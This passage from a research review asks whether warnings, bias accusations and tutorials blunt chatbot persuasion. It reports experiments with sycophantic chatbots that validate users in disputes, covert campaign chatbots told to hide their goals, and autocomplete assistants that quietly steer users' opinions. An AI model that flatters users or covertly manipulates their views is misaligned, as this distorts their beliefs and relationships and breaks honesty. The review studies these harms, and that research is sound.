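People who saw the disclosure reported more counterarguing, and their messages also contained more open disagreement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in messages from 15.5% of people who had seen the disclosure, compared with 7.1% of those with no notice and 7.5% of those with the label. Anger rose by only 0.13 on a seven-point scale, which was not significant, and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. The disclosure therefore seems to have worked more by making people critical than by making them angry. However, people answered the question about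 the policy before those about anger and counterarguing, so their first answer may have influenced the later ones.

It is hard to say which part of the disclosure mattered, because people learned the chatbot's aim, side and method, learned that it was hiding something, and saw a reminder throughout the conversation. No group received only a general warning like Orchinik and Rand's. The chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal may have been the most damaging detail, since it makes the campaign look dishonest.

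Warning people about a commercial motive did much less in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. A "Sponsored" label and a briefing that the chatbot would promote some products lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored product from about 61% to 55.5%. Someone choosing a book usually has no settled opinion to defend, and may not mind that the seller wants to promote a book she likes.

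### Telling people that the chatbot favours the other party

A politician who wants to discredit a chatbot is more likely to call it biased than to publish its instructions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such an accusation in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Around the turn of 2026, they had 2,144 Americans each talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. The six misconceptions included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, had instructions to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists without making up evidence.

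Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias. Another read an even-handed notice that developers try to make AI systems balanced but that some limitations remain. The other two groups read that ChatGPT had learned from material skewed towards the party they opposed (left-leaning sources for Republicans, right-leaning ones for Democrats). One of these two groups also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Members of both parties in this group saw a genuine photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

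The table shows how far agreement with the misconception fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Notice before the conversation | Fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | n/a |
| Skewed training data | 0.93 | 23% (interval 9% to 35%) |
| Skewed training data and details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (interval 16% to 40%) |

Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who were unwarned also gave it up altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who had read about Altman. The percentages in the table probably understate the warnings' effect, for the same reason as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just endorsed a mistaken statement, and some would have backed away from it without any conversation.

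The even-handed notice had almost no effect. According to figures in an earlier version of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, it reduced the fall in agreement by 0.03 points, and the data rule out a reduction of much more than a sixth. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't name a side either, but it worked. The wording may explain the difference, because their warning discussed motives and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice was mostly reassurance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label also gave people no reason to suspect a motive. But nobody has compared these notices in a single experiment, and the studies used different topics and chatbots.

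### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison expected that warned people might stop making an effort, since someone who thinks a chatbot is biased can ignore it. To test this, they had a language model read the conversations in pairs and judge which person was more argumentative. They turned about 60 comparisons per conversation into a score, scored dismissiveness the same way, and counted the words each person wrote.

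People who had read about Altman wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they disengaged or dismissed the chatbot's evidence, although the dismissiveness score was the less reliable of the two. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a similar pattern. Once people were free to leave, those who had seen the disclosure stayed slightly longer, writing an average of 3.4 messages compared with 3.0 among people with no notice. But participants in both experiments were taking a paid survey and had to complete two or three rounds, whereas someone who distrusts a campaign's chatbot outside a survey can close the window.

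DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute the extra arguing to partisanship, meaning that people defend a conclusion harder when the other side attacks it. If so, the warning should have worked best on committed partisans, or on people whose misconception matched their party's position. It didn't clearly work better on either group, although these subgroups were small. People may instead argue more with anyone they think has an agenda.

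People also argue with chatbots they consider naive. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on conversations from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Nobody had warned these people about bias, but some resisted because they thought the chatbot believed whatever official sources told it. Wardle and colleagues argue that people bring their own ideas about what a chatbot is and whose interests it serves, and that experiments miss this when they only compare opinions before and after a conversation. The same warning might then do little for someone who already suspects the chatbot and much more for someone who thinks of it as a neutral reference book. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether people's initial trust in AI changed the warnings' effect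 and found no evidence that it did.

### When the chatbot is right

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who were persuaded gave up a mistaken belief, so the warnings left more people believing that tax cuts pay for themselves. Economists' consensus can be wrong, and some of the six statements are more debatable than others, but the chatbot was told to be truthful and mostly argued against errors.

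The warnings also worked regardless of whether they were fair. Republicans and Democrats read opposite claims about the same chatbot's bias, though the chatbot can't on balance favour both parties. Each claim rested on real facts, selected to point in one direction. Members of both parties saw the chatbot as more biased and were persuaded less. Anyone who wants voters to ignore accurate corrections could use the same technique.

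The damage extended beyond one conversation. People who had read about Altman were less willing to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (d = −0.10). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure did comparable harm to the campaign, since people found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform the public, and an honest health campaign that disclosed its aims could meet the same disapproval.

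Results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, without further help, warned people are unlikely to learn to resist false claims while accepting true ones. Their chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. A warning gives people a reason to argue, but not the facts they would need to identify the false claims.

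None of these experiments included both an accurate and a misleading chatbot on the same topic, so none tested discernment. We can't conclude that people resist one-sided arguments more from the 28% reduction for correct information and the 48% reduction for political arguments, because the two studies used different warnings and measures. Many of the arguments in Orchinik and Rand's experiments were presumably sound. The chatbot argued for both sides of questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as the minimum wage, so a warned person whose views changed less was not necessarily better off.

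Whether it is worth making people harder to persuade in general depends on what they would otherwise hear. It probably is for users about to encounter a covert political campaign. But if every chatbot permanently displayed the same warning, users would mostly see it while asking ordinary questions, when they want to accept a good answer.

### Playing the part of a model in training

Teaching people how chatbots work might protect them better than warning them about a chatbot's aims, because it would give them some basis for judging what they read. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model being trained. They first predict the next word in a sentence, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of text. Next they imitate example answers. Finally they choose between two acceptable answers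 and learn which one a scoring system prefers, which is how developers steer a model towards responses people like. Each choice raises or lowers a score.

The tutorial also covers persuasion. Players come across manipulative text among the training examples, write persuasive messages about losing weight, and see how a model can appeal to emotions or adapt to its reader.

Fan and colleagues gave the tutorial to some of their 274 American participants and showed the others an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that either asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular reason, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Participants knew the payments were imaginary.

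People who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot. The percentage reduction in the share of people who complied is smaller than that. If half of the video group had complied, for example, about 37% of the LLMimic group would have. The estimate is very uncertain. It was barely significant (P = 0.045), and the data are consistent with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%.

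A mediation analysis by Fan and colleagues found that self-rated AI literacy did not explain why players resisted persuasion. For it to be the explanation, the tutorial had to raise literacy, and people with higher literacy had to be harder to persuade. The tutorial did raise self-rated literacy, to 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4 in the video group, but people who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade (P = 0.72). Trust in AI did not explain the resistance either, because it fell by similar amounts in both groups.

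One likely reason is that the questionnaire measured confidence. It covered skills such as understanding AI, applying it and choosing a tool to program it. A person can feel more capable of all these and still not notice when a chatbot is flattering her or inventing a deadline. What players learned about persuasion may have mattered more, in which case the tutorial worked partly as a warning or an inoculation. A video with the same examples of manipulation would have been a better comparison than a history of AI, because it would have shown whether playing the role of the model added anything. The experiment was also small, so it may have missed a real link with literacy, or part of the effect on persuasion may have been luck.

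The tutorial did not clearly improve discernment. Compliance was lower in all three situations, including the request from a genuine charity. Fan and colleagues find the amounts people pledged encouraging. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic players offered more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, so if the tutorial changed who agreed to pay, the two groups of payers are not comparable.

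### Did warned people just give the expected answer?

Study participants can easily guess what the researchers expect if they are warned that a chatbot may manipulate them and then answer the same question before and after talking to it. They might report less change in their views than they feel, to help the researchers. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect, and it could make warned people appear less persuaded than unwarned people even if the warning protected nobody.

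Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested whether people behave this way by telling some of them the hypothesis. One experiment asked people to divide a dollar with a stranger, another presented a moral dilemma and the last tried to change attitudes towards a group. In the dollar experiment, 57% of people who read that the researchers expected more generosity later named generosity as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of people who read nothing. But the first group gave only about 3 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three experiments, with 2,252 people, hinting that the researchers expected higher responses changed responses by a d of 0.07, and hinting that they expected lower ones by −0.05, but neither effect was significant.

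Effects of that size are much smaller than the warnings' effects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure had a d of 0.25, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings had a d of 0.18 and 0.22. But in the experiment on group attitudes, which most resembles the chatbot studies, a hint that the researchers expected less change had an effect of −0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.13. That experiment alone can't rule out a demand effect as large as the warnings' effects.

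Earlier research also found larger effects in some settings. Woodley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, mostly of students in laboratories, that found an average effect of 0.21. They also cite experiments on economic games in which researchers openly asked people to change their behaviour as a favour, and people changed it by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. The chatbot warnings contained no such request.

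Several results from the warning studies are hard to explain by participants guessing what the researchers wanted. People who wanted to please Orchinik and Rand could have reported much less trust in AI, but reported trust hardly changed. The sycophancy banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also gave users a strong hint about what the researchers expected, but it didn't reliably change users' views of their quarrels. The extra disagreement in people's messages came before the final questions, although someone who had decided to act sceptical might have started during the conversation.

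Pride is harder to rule out. Admitting a change of mind is more embarrassing just after reading that a chatbot will try to manipulate you, so people might hide it to avoid looking gullible, whatever they think the researchers want. Woodley and colleagues' experiments don't address this, because confirming the researchers' hypotheses wasn't embarrassing for participants.

A delayed survey would help, since people have less reason to keep pretending weeks later, once the warning is gone. Hackenburg and colleagues argue similarly that a persuasive effect that remains after months is unlikely to come from people telling researchers what they want to hear. Orchinik and Rand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and DiGiuseppe and Robison all measured opinions only in the same session as the warning. A follow-up would have to come fairly soon, because once a chatbot's influence has shrunk to 1.9 points,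 even a warning that halved it would make a difference of less than one point, which only a very large experiment could detect.

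## Why can a warning about flattery change trust but not influence?

In the political experiments, the chatbot argued for something people disagreed with, and the warning gave them a reason to object. A sycophantic chatbot seldom gives its user anything to object to. Suppose a woman has fallen out with her sister after cancelling their holiday, and she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. It replies that cancelling was understandable and gives three reasons why. She can see a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot may agree with her even when she is wrong. To act on that warning, she would have to make her sister's case herself, just after reading three arguments for her own side.

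*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and separated agreement with a user's beliefs from flattery of the user as a person. Either can be open, as when a chatbot praises an idea, or hidden in what a reply leaves out. Of the 106 experts surveyed, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. The reply about the holiday could affect the woman by selecting the evidence she sees or by making her feel good about herself, and a warning might block one of these effects but not the other.

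### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that selected evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't want flattery. Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The true rule is "any even numbers", but she thinks this is only 40% likely and that "even numbers rising by two" is 60% likely. She tells a chatbot her favoured rule and asks for another example. Most sequences of even numbers don't rise by two, so a random example would probably refute her guess. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks one that fits it, such as 8-10-12.

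She assumes that the example came up by chance. If one in ten even sequences rises by two, 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under her rule as under the other rule. Her confidence in her rule then rises from 60% to 94% under Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and a second similar example raises it above 99%. Both examples obey the true rule, so checking them for errors wouldn't help her.

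Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations do not change people's beliefs on average. In the example, if 60% of people name the wrong rule and 40% the right one, the average probability they give to the wrong rule is still 60% after the chatbot's reply, although most of them have become surer of the rule they named.

At most, a warning can tell a user how the chatbot picked its examples, so that she can ignore them and stay at 60%. To learn that her guess is wrong, she needs to see a sequence like 2-8-14, which the warning doesn't provide.

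To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play this game with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, over three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each round, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
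| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When the chatbot had no instructions on choosing sequences, people found the rule about as rarely, and were about as confident, as when it was told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but not which sequences to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so this experiment gives no sign that praise kept people from finding it. However, the groups had only about 100 people each, and the difference in discovery between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance (P = 0.14). More people in the random group left before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), though that can hardly explain a gap of more than 60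 points in confidence.

Politics seems to work in a similar way, though it has stakes that a guessing game about numbers lacks. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations about politics with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. It tested one-sided facts and validation as possible causes. The facts changed people's opinions, and the validation made them enjoy the conversation.

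Agreement doesn't always strengthen people's existing views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analyses 10,022 conversations about 30 tasks. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, raising more considerations for the option a person already leaned towards than against it, yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leaning. This may be because people have usually thought of the arguments for their own preference, so even a few arguments against it give them something new to consider. If so, a chatbot that agrees most of the time may still be useful, and the harm comes mainly from one that leaves out the other side.

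### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models side with the user in a personal dispute. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

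Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. Afterwards, those it had affirmed rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (interval 0.81 to 1.26) than the others did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change something about themselves (interval 0.22 to 0.75).

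In two further experiments, people imagined a dispute, read one reply about it and wrote to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. In an exploratory analysis, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective. This omission resembles the missing sequences in the number game.

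The 1.03-point difference may overstate the effect of flattery, because the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved, and some people may have lost confidence after criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These measures differ from feeling in the right, but the results suggest that a warning may have less influence to remove than the 1.03 points imply.

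Before anyone tested a banner, one of the imagined-dispute experiments showed that trust could change without a significant change in influence. Some people believed that a human had written the reply, and others believed that an AI system had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less, by 1.09 points on moral trust (belief in an adviser's integrity) and 0.56 points on performance trust (belief in its competence). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they felt in the right or in their willingness to repair the relationship.

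Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. They measured perceived objectivity but did not vary it, so the finding doesn't show that a warning would protect people by making the adviser seem less objective. People may call an adviser objective because they like its verdict, in which case lowering that rating wouldn't reduce the verdict's influence.

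### Three banners over a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested banners with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute in an eight-turn chat with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. One group saw no banner. The other three each saw a different banner throughout the conversation: a plain statement that the chatbot was AI and not human, a warning about sycophancy, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of d = 0.15 between any banner and no banner.

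The table shows each banner's effect as a d. For the last row, a positive number would be an improvement.

| Outcome | Plain AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | below 0.08 in size | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | below 0.08 in size | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | below 0.08 in size | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | below 0.08 in size | −0.15 | −0.11 |
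| Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain label, the kind of notice disclosure laws usually require, had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings significantly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and people's interest in coming back. Mentioning the harms didn't make the warning noticeably stronger, although only the longer version reduced how highly people rated the replies (−0.14).

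Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests for one measure, people's belief that they were right. That belief fell by 0.08 or 0.09, close to the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, and the intervals for the two warnings allow for reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20. Both intervals include the 0.18 reduction that one of DiGiuseppe and Robison's bias warnings produced in the experiment on economic misconceptions.

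The experiment can't show what share of the influence the banners removed, because every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot. The earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues allows a rough estimate because it used the same kind of chatbot and the same questions. If its two groups were equal in size, the 1.03-point difference corresponds to a d of about 0.63. The two warnings would then have removed about an eighth or a seventh of the influence on people's belief that they were right, though the data would also be consistent with nearly a third. The total influence would probably be smaller, and the share removed larger, if measured against a neutral chatbot.

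The results on willingness to repair are more clearly negative, at least for the longer warning. In *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*, Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) tested six interventions with 3,982 people and found a wider gap between perception and influence. The interventions lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by g = 0.23, about twice as much as the banners did, but reduced attitude change by only 0.04. This makes it hard to argue that the banners failed only because they didn't make people suspicious enough. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot causes in political discussions.

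### What would a perfectly rational user do with the warning?

A simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests that warnings should help a lot. All the simulated users update their beliefs perfectly, but some know nothing about sycophancy, while others know the chatbot's strategy, including that it may make up evidence, but are unsure how sycophantic it is. The informed users spiralled into false beliefs much less often at every level of sycophancy.

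They still did so sometimes. Their risk declined once the chatbot was sycophantic enough for them to recognise the pattern quickly and become sceptical. A chatbot that flatters in moderation may thus be harder for a warned person to handle than one that agrees with everything.

Real users receive much less help than these simulated ones. The woman learns from a banner only that the chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong. She still doesn't know how often this happens, whether it is happening now or which considerations are missing. She also has to keep the warning in mind for eight turns while reading sympathetic replies about something that upset her.

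### Does feeling understood cancel the warning?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's deliberate judgement of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings. Consistent with this, people who saw their warning banners felt about as understood, validated and cared for as people who didn't (all differences were 0.07 or smaller).

There is good evidence that this feeling attracts people to sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. This group more often said that their chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot may not have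 been looking for objectivity, so a warning that it lacks objectivity might not put them off.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with one of the three chatbots every other day, and a control group used none. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family (d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (d = 0.20), although they spent no less time with other people.

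In a mediation analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift in where people wanted to seek advice, perceived helpfulness for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the three factors overlap, so the analysis can't isolate the contribution of feeling understood.

But wanting to return to a chatbot is different from believing what it implies about a quarrel. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one, but they were not significantly more certain of their views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues likewise found that enjoyment came from validation, while changes of opinion came from one-sided facts. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people felt equally in the right whether a sycophantic reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like.

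Feeling understood therefore explains the appeal of these chatbots better than their influence. The political results may not fully apply to personal disputes, since someone who has quarrelled with her sister isn't looking for facts in the way that a person discussing gun control is. Being told that she behaved well is itself a form of validation, so it is hard to separate the evidence from the comfort.

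Knowing a chatbot's risks may not be enough to make people stop using it, either. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, some of whom also kept diaries. Participants described one-sided validation and dependency. They knew of such risks but kept using the chatbots because other support was unavailable, too expensive or inadequate.

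### "It may agree with you even when you are wrong"

People tend to believe that biased messages influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this effect may weaken sycophancy warnings, although they didn't measure it. The woman can believe the banner and still see no reason to apply it to herself. It warns about agreement with someone who is wrong, and she is still trying to find out whether she was wrong. If she already thinks she was right, the chatbot's agreement will seem correct to her.

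Users also have trouble recognizing sycophancy when they encounter it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Half noticed no difference. Many of the others attributed the difference to their own knowledge or to how they had phrased their questions. One participant saw that the first chatbot had simply validated ideas while the second had warned about mistakes, "but it could have been the way I prompted". In the experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. A user who watches for bias by that standard will suspect a chatbot when it challenges them rather than when it flatters them.

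If people exempt themselves from a warning, it should work better once they have seen that it applies to them. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tested this with advertising in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that used real experts from those that used false ones, such as actors dressed as professionals. Afterwards, the students found the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. In a second experiment, the lesson lasted, carried over to new advertisements and worked outside the laboratory.

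The third experiment addressed people's belief that they are immune. Some students read that people like them were vulnerable to misleading advertisements. Others first rated an advertisement with a false expert, and were then told that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. The second group resisted misleading advertisements better than the first. A banner resembles the weaker warning, because users read that people are vulnerable and have to decide for themselves whether that includes them.

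The result may not transfer fully to chatbots. Anyone who knows to look can spot the false expert in the advertisement, but a sycophantic reply may contain nothing false, and the user can't see an argument that the chatbot has left out. The advertiser was also clearly trying to deceive the students in Sagarin and colleagues' study, while a chatbot that flatters seems to be on the user's side.

Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot will often agree both with a user who asks whether films are getting longer and with one who asks whether they are getting shorter. The woman could test for this by starting a new chat and describing the cancelled holiday as her sister would. If the chatbot then took her sister's side, she would see that it had flattered her, and she would also have the reasons that its first reply left out.

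## Why do warnings fail against biased writing assistants?

When someone uses a biased writing assistant, the one-sided arguments end up in her own essay, mixed with sentences she wrote herself, whereas with a flattering chatbot they at least appear in the chatbot's own replies.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that a biased writing assistant can change what people think as well as what they write. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever they paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word.

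People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 with the critical one. Only 30% of people whose view the assistant contradicted noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers: "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

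If people are swayed because they don't notice the bias, the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and their colleagues tried this in research published in March 2026.

### Half a point on a five-point scale

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the research, which included two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another used GPT-3.5 autocomplete that favoured testing and suggested about 24 words at a time, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

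Afterwards, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written alone. That would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effect of the chatbot that argued openly in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole shift. But the assistant's users may have paid more attention to the arguments, because people can skim a list, whereas suggestions keep appearing where they are typing.

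About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its text, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This finding is probably stronger because these people probably started out further from the assistant's position than other users did. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the average moved when the researchers counted them.

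In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of people who wrote with it again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

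Some participants read a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others got a debriefing straight afterwards. Neither treatment reduced the shift.

### How certain is it that the warning failed?

None of the press accounts gives the size of the warning's effect or a confidence interval, so readers can't tell from them how large a benefit the experiment could have missed. Williams-Ceci's comments to Dolan don't resolve this question. She says that neither treatment "made any dent" in the shift, which would mean the effect was about zero, but also that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" it, which could describe a modest reduction that was not statistically significant.

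Suppose the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly into four groups, and changes of opinion had a standard deviation of one point. The confidence interval for the difference between warned and unwarned users would then extend about 0.17 points in each direction. Even if the estimate was zero, the warning could have reduced a half-point shift in opinion by about a third. Orchinik and Rand's warnings removed between a quarter and a half of a chatbot's influence, so this experiment might have missed an effect at the lower end of that range.

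The accounts also differ on the warning's content. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes it as a warning about misinformation, but also quotes Naaman saying the researchers told people the AI was biased. Science News compares it to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes.

A warning about mistakes would be a poor fit for this assistant because its bias lay in offering arguments for only one side, which is hard to see in any single suggestion. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That is a common legal argument, and a writer who checked it for errors would find that lawyers disagree about it.

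It would also help to know whether warned people remembered the warning and found the suggestions less balanced. If they didn't, a more noticeable warning might work. If they did and their opinions still shifted, the problem is harder to fix.

The desire to please researchers can't easily explain the result, since it should have made the warning look more effective than it was.

### Using less of the assistant's text

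A notice can at least change how much people take from a writing assistant. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 Indians and Americans use autocomplete from GPT-4o to write short pieces, such as one about a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave. Some first saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as how highly it rated family, work and religion.

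The AI supplied 24% of the final text for people who saw the charts before answering any questions about their own values, compared with 36% for people who saw no charts. In two other versions, people answered those questions first, and the effects were smaller and not significant. Gao and colleagues appear to have counted each person's two pieces as independent observations, which makes the main result look more certain than it is.

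They didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed. If people still move towards an assistant's position when they accept none of its text, accepting less of the text may not protect them much.

### Three ways that writing could change the writer

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a biased assistant to write about social media, showing them a replay of their session. Without an assistant, writers search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. These writers often saw a suggestion before they had finished thinking, and started judging whether they agreed with it instead. If they agreed, they built on it. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

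Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers may have prompted some of these suggestions themselves, since the assistant continued whatever they had already begun. But the finding suggests that a writer can reject every suggested sentence and still write about the assistant's topics.

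Suppose a woman who mildly supports the death penalty writes about it with an assistant biased against it. She accepts a suggested sentence about wrongful convictions and adds a case she remembers from the news. Williams-Ceci names three possible mechanisms by which this could change her opinion.

One possibility is cognitive dissonance. When a user's essay ends up arguing against something she supports, she can relieve the discomfort by moving her opinion closer to what she wrote. To prevent this, a warning would have to convince her that the essay says what it does because the assistant steered her. But she chose each sentence and could have deleted any of them, so she may not accept that explanation.

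According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would, especially when those attitudes are weak. They don't need to feel any discomfort for this to happen. The woman sees several arguments against the death penalty in her essay and concludes that she must have doubts about it. A warning would have to stop her from treating the essay as evidence of what she thinks, and for that she would need to know which ideas were hers.

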